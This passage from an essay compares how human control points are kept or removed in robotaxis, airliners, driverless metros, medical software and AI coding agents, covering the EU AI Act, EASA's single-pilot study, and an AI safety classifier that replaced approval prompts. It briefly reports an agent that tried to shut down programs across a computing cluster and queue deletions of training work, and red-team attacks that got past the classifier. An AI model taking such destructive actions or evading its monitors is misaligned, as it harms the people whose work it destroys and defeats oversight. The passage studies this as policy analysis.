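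Emergency guides can help crews find the right method faster, and Mullin's bill would put every company's guide on a public website. But if a car has no steering wheel, its guide can't include instructions for driving it away, so the crew has to call the company or a tow truck.

Tesla has tried to close this gap with remote driving. When all other options have failed, its staff can take over a stopped car so that nobody has to wait for a field crew. The system first checks the connection quality and the car's condition, so it may not work in a blackout or after a crash, when a crew is most likely to need it.

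The delay grows with the number of cars. Suppose the 62 cars retrieved in San Francisco had had no manual controls, and ten company crews had each needed half an hour per car. Clearing them all would have taken more than three hours, even if the crews could have driven freely through the jam.

### Which failures a wheel would have cured

The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian, the Waymo cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout and the Waymo car that passed the school bus all had a steering wheel and pedals, but these prevented none of the failures. The Cruise car had nobody inside to use them. The Zoox car at the fire was also empty, so nobody could have used a steering wheel if it had had one. Some riders could have driven out of the jam during the blackout if Waymo had allowed it, but other cars were empty.

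Manual controls did help after the failure, when somebody could get into a stalled Waymo and move it. The best argument for them on this record is therefore more about firefighters and tow crews than about riders, who are unlikely to take over in time.

The industry's main reply to its critics is its crash record. In an update for Markey, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Crash counts do not include blocked emergency vehicles, even if a patient dies after an ambulance is delayed.

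A fire crew can also clear a road without a steering wheel, because it only has to release the car's brakes and steer it a short distance at walking pace. Attendants on the shuttle buses in Sakai, Japan, could do this with a hand-held controller. The minimum standard in Mullin's bill could require a common socket for such a device on every robotaxi, so that any crew could move any company's car. The controller would need a key or a code to keep thieves from using it, and each fire engine would have to carry a controller that worked when the phone network was down.

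## What the car precedent suggests for other AI systems

Systems besides cars have points where a human can intervene. Airliners have a second pilot, doctors check the results of diagnostic software, and many AI programs ask the user before they delete a file. Lawmakers have begun to require such points in some fields, while companies are removing them in others.

### What the EU requires of high-risk AI

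Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

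This rule is looser than the American foot-brake rule. People need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may leave some of the arrangements to the organisation that uses the system. The article does not require the overseer to be on site or to watch constantly, so a remote supervisor like the one German law prescribes for driverless cars could probably satisfy it. The article does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. Those laws will adopt matching requirements later, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

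That regulation, in force since July 2026, also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company can therefore avoid the duties by launching early. Makers of cars without pedals had no such option, because the foot-brake rule already applied to the first car they built.

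### The second pilot

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, for two hours or more at a time, while the other sleeps. A later step would be to have a single pilot for the whole flight. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether the first proposal could be as safe as today's two-pilot flying.

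The study's final report on the proposal is Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The project drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. It found several jobs that nobody would do while the second pilot slept:

- Pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and corrected it only after the other pilot came back.
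- A pilot notices when the other one falls ill. One simulation put the average time at about 90 seconds, and the researchers found no sensors that could do this as reliably.
- A second pilot can take over at once. People who have just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes, and they judge their own condition poorly.

Another, simpler problem was that a lone pilot could not leave the seat, and healthy pilots go to the toilet roughly every two hours.

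EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It plans to develop the new technology in cockpits that still have two pilots and collect data there before it considers removing one. The agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

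### Driverless metros

Metros have gone much further. Paris opened a line without drivers in 1998 and later converted its oldest line, which had run with drivers for more than a century. Staff in a control room supervise the trains.

Driverless metro trains were possible largely because they run on closed tracks. The signalling system monitors every train's position, platform doors can keep people off the rails, and a stopped train is usually safe. In the terms used for cars, their operational design domain (ODD) is very narrow. Many driverless trains still have a control panel under a locked cover so that staff can move a train that has failed.

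That panel was useful in Yokohama in June 2019, when a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the direction command from reaching the motors. The operator was able to put drivers on its trains for nearly three months while it dealt with the fault, but only because the trains still had controls and it still had people who could use them.

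### AI agents and the approval prompt

An AI agent can act by itself using software tools, for instance to run code or send messages. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each action, but many users switched the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among users with 750 sessions.

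Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypassed the checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 the company made a classifier the default in place of the prompts for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier is a separate AI check that reviews each action and blocks the dangerous ones. Users can still choose the prompts.

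Anthropic had first compared the classifier with people. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Researchers found a similar decline in people who watch over self-driving cars.

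Keeping the testers as a second check would have added little, because they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. But developers protecting their own code would have to be more than six times as alert as the testers to match the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

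Users can also still interrupt the agent while it works. Experienced users do so in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. They have stopped approving actions in advance and more often step in when something goes wrong. A robotaxi rider with a stop button is in a similar position, but sees much less of what the software is about to do.

### Five features that made cars governable

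Five features of the car case gave regulators leverage over the removal of manual controls. The comparison below is an inference from the car record, not from a published source. In it, "medical decision system" means software that diagnoses patients or recommends treatment.

| Feature | Software agent | Medical decision system | Cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule names the control | No | Partly; rules refer to a doctor's review | Yes; two pilots |
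| Stopping is usually safe | Mostly, but it cannot undo actions | Yes for advice, no for treatment in progress | No |
| Someone can count exposure and harm | Poorly | Decisions yes, errors only later | Yes, but accidents are too rare to compare |
| The fleet is identifiable and can be capped | Only within a developer's own product | Yes | Yes |
| An authority can withdraw permission | Usually there is no permission to withdraw | Yes, while doctors can still do the job | Yes |

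#### A rule that names the control

The brake standard required a foot control, so no company could leave out the pedal without being noticed. Google had to write to NHTSA about it, and NHTSA had a specific provision to cite when it questioned Zoox and Tesla. Violations of the two-pilot rule are similarly easy to notice because anyone can count the pilots.

No comparable rule covers software agents. Anthropic changed its default with an announcement on its website, and ordinary coding agents are not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

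Medical software falls in between. In the United States, some software that advises doctors stays outside medical device regulation only if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If the maker removes the doctor, the software becomes a regulated device, even though the law does not name a specific control such as a button.

A rule that names a part is easy to enforce but slow to change. NHTSA took more than ten years after its letter to Google to propose an amendment. Article 14 avoids that problem by mostly describing what people must be able to do, so a new design may comply without new legislation. But two authorities can disagree about whether a person who could stop a system in theory can do so in practice.

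#### A safe state

Stopping a car can go badly, as the Cruise and San Francisco cases show, but a car can usually stop and an airliner in flight cannot. If the only pilot at the controls collapsed, the autopilot would have to fly safely until the other pilot was fit to take over. At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers 525 kilometres in 35 minutes. Some small aircraft can land themselves in an emergency, and an airliner with one pilot at the controls would probably need to be able to do the same.

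A software agent is easy to stop, and most of what it does can be repaired. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Stopping an agent cannot unsend an email, and stopping it halfway through a task can leave a mess. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

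The agent does have one advantage over a Level 3 car, which is that it can give a person more time to respond. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. It can wait hours for an answer, whereas a car at motorway speed can give its driver only seconds.

For diagnostic software, the safe state is to pass the case to a doctor, which takes time. For software that also delivers treatment, stopping can be unsafe. An insulin pump that shut down would leave a diabetic without insulin, so automated pumps usually fall back to a preset dose.

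#### Exposure that someone can count

Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because they can count miles and crashes, even if they have to judge some crash reports by hand. Aviation authorities count even more carefully, but they have too few accidents to compare. Suppose that airliners have one fatal accident per 5 million flights. To be 95% confident that flying with one pilot in the cruise is no worse, a regulator would need about 15 million such flights without a fatal accident. An airline with 100 long-haul aircraft, each making two flights a day, would take more than 200 years to fly that many. EASA therefore has to rely on simulators and on less serious incidents.

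Hospitals can count how many scans a program reads, but may not learn for years which of its results were wrong. They can find out sooner by sending a sample of the cases to specialists.

Software agents are the hardest to count. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests from its customers' programs into sessions, so it cannot tell how long each agent works or what its actions add up to. An agent's mistake also doesn't produce anything like a police report. To compare manual approval with the classifier, Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the classifier sessions. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose the classifier.

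#### A fleet with a limit

NHTSA knows how many vehicles Zoox has, and the law limits how many the company can add each year. Every airliner is registered, and every airline needs a licence to operate. A health authority could limit a new diagnostic program to a list of hospitals.

A cap on the number of software agents would have little effect, because a company can start another copy in seconds. Regulators could instead limit which systems an agent may change, or how many customers get a new mode at first. Anthropic voluntarily did something like the second when it changed the default for individuals and small teams first and gave large companies' administrators time to review it. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody has a list of the copies.

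#### Permission that an authority can withdraw

The conditions of Zoox's exemption let NHTSA order its vehicles off the road. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a similar power in September 2026, when it ended an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, which otherwise need two. The exemption had lasted 40 years and affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old conditions (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The case shows that an authority can restore a human intervention point long after it has let operators remove it, and that operators may stop following the conditions in the meantime.

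Withdrawing an automated system works only if somebody can still do the job. Riders can take another taxi if Zoox's cars stop, and Yokohama could put drivers back on its trains. A hospital that has stopped training people to read a certain kind of scan could not go back to human readers as easily. To keep withdrawal possible, regulators would have to require the hospital to maintain some of those skills, which would reduce the savings that made the software attractive.

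Most software agents operate without a permission that a regulator could withdraw. An authority could act under consumer or product law after harm had occurred, much as NHTSA does with defects. Customers would be slow to accept a sudden ban on an agent they had built into their daily work.

### Cautions from the car record

The car record also contains warnings, though applying them to other AI systems is again an inference. NHTSA judged Zoox's vehicle part by part, from brakes to mirrors, while no federal standard measured how well the software drove. Anthropic's trial has a similar limit. It shows that the classifier catches dangerous commands better than a distracted person does, but not that the agent is competent at the work or should have access to a company's live systems. The standard was also low, because the trial compared the classifier with actual users, who mostly clicked "yes".

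Medical regulators have shown that an automated system's decisions can be tested directly. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that screens diabetics for eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, the program detected about 87% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. The agency therefore had a direct measure of the program's competence before allowing it to work without a doctor. Driving is harder to test because a car encounters many more situations than a screening program, which answers one question about one kind of image.

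Products can also change before regulators act. Tesla's Cybercabs were carrying passengers before NHTSA had settled whether they complied. The approval prompt disappeared even faster. Anthropic made its classifier the default more than a year before the AI Act's human-oversight duties begin, and by then many users had already stopped reading the prompts or switched them off. Rules based on the prompt would have come too late to preserve the habit of reading it.

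In aviation the rule came first, and manufacturers had to persuade EASA before any airline could fly with one pilot in the cruise.

The two regulators also dealt differently with missing evidence. Tesla kept its answer to NHTSA confidential, and its cars stayed in service. The aircraft manufacturers gave Rutten and colleagues no details of several systems meant to help a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. This counted against the proposal because EASA was asking whether anyone had demonstrated equivalent safety.

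Anthropic published its main results and let Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets of attacks, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Outsiders learn more from such tests than from a confidential filing, but no law required Anthropic to allow the tests or publish results, and it chose the testers and decided what to publish.

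### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues against treating human involvement as a safeguard. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required that a person keep the final say, and some called for "meaningful" oversight.

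He found that none of these approaches had much evidence behind it. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. People who do use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often overridden a program's advice to release defendants, and some treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explaining a program's reasoning does not reliably help, and it sometimes makes people trust wrong answers more.

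Green also objects that the requirement does harm even when the overseer does nothing, because it gives officials a false sense of security and they adopt programs they would otherwise reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, partly because the judges could overrule it. Green thinks that reassurance is misplaced. If a program is so unreliable that people must regularly overrule it, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

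Most of his evidence is about software that advises officials rather than machines that act by themselves, and it is mixed. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening program's errors. But his argument applies well to the brake pedal. The takeover research gives little reason to think that a rider in the back seat could prevent a sudden crash, so requiring a pedal in that case might reassure the public more than it protects anyone.

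Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that any human overseer can do the job, and wait for public review and approval. He does not conclude that the machine should run alone. A carmaker could not cite him in support of removing the pedal without also showing that its software was fit to drive. Under his test, a regulator that wanted to keep the pedal would also need evidence that a human could oversee the software.

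### Elish and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, draws a lesson for AI from aircraft and cars. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

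One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The plane crashed less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand.

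Elish applied the idea to the Uber crash in Tempe. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Later events fit Elish's account. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was partly to blame, but Uber had designed the car to rely on her.

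Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to trace the cause before the public heard about it. This suggests that a practical safeguard for AI systems is to keep records good enough for investigators to establish what the software did before anyone assigns blame.

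Taking the controls out of a car relieves riders of this kind of blame, since nobody can accuse them of failing to brake, but it may only move the blame to somebody else. Elish did not discuss remote assistants, who are now the people nearest to a robotaxi's mistakes. A Waymo assistant who gives a wrong answer about a school bus is in much the position she describes. Users of AI agents face the same risk, because somebody who approves a destructive command out of habit will appear in the log as the person who allowed it.

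### The case for keeping a person

Pilots and transport workers defend mandatory human control most firmly. The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, objects that the new crew concepts would take highly qualified safety professionals off the flight deck. It argues that the first proposal is meant to extend the legal limits on how long crews may fly. The study for EASA lends this some support, since it predicted no economic benefit unless regulators changed those limits. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. It calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and expects cuts to cabin, ground and control-tower staff to follow.

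Both groups are defending their members' jobs, but the simulator study supports them on specific points. A second pilot is trained, awake and at the controls, and checks the other's work throughout the flight. A taxi rider does no such checking, and a programmer who clicks through dozens of prompts does very little. Air France 447 shows that a full crew can still lose an aircraft, but it is weak evidence for a smaller crew, because the proposal would leave one pilot alone to face a similar failure while the other woke up.

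Legislators have another reason for wanting a person involved, which Green describes before criticising their policies. Decisions about prison, benefits or a child's safety should take account of the individual's circumstances, and a program that follows fixed rules may have no way to consider a fact that its designers left out. A person can also hear an appeal. This reason does not apply to driving, because a passenger wants the car to avoid a crash and does not need it to weigh a personal case. The robotaxi record is therefore a poor guide to whether a court or a welfare office may do without a human decision-maker. Green replies that people who see a program's score tend to give more weight to whatever it measures, so keeping a judge does not guarantee an independent judgement.

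Both sides could test their claims about human overseers more often. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each tester's session to measure how often people would stop it. A hospital could slip known errors into the results its doctors review, and airlines already put their pilots through regular simulated emergencies. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice malfunctions and intervene, but it does not prescribe such a test or a minimum score.
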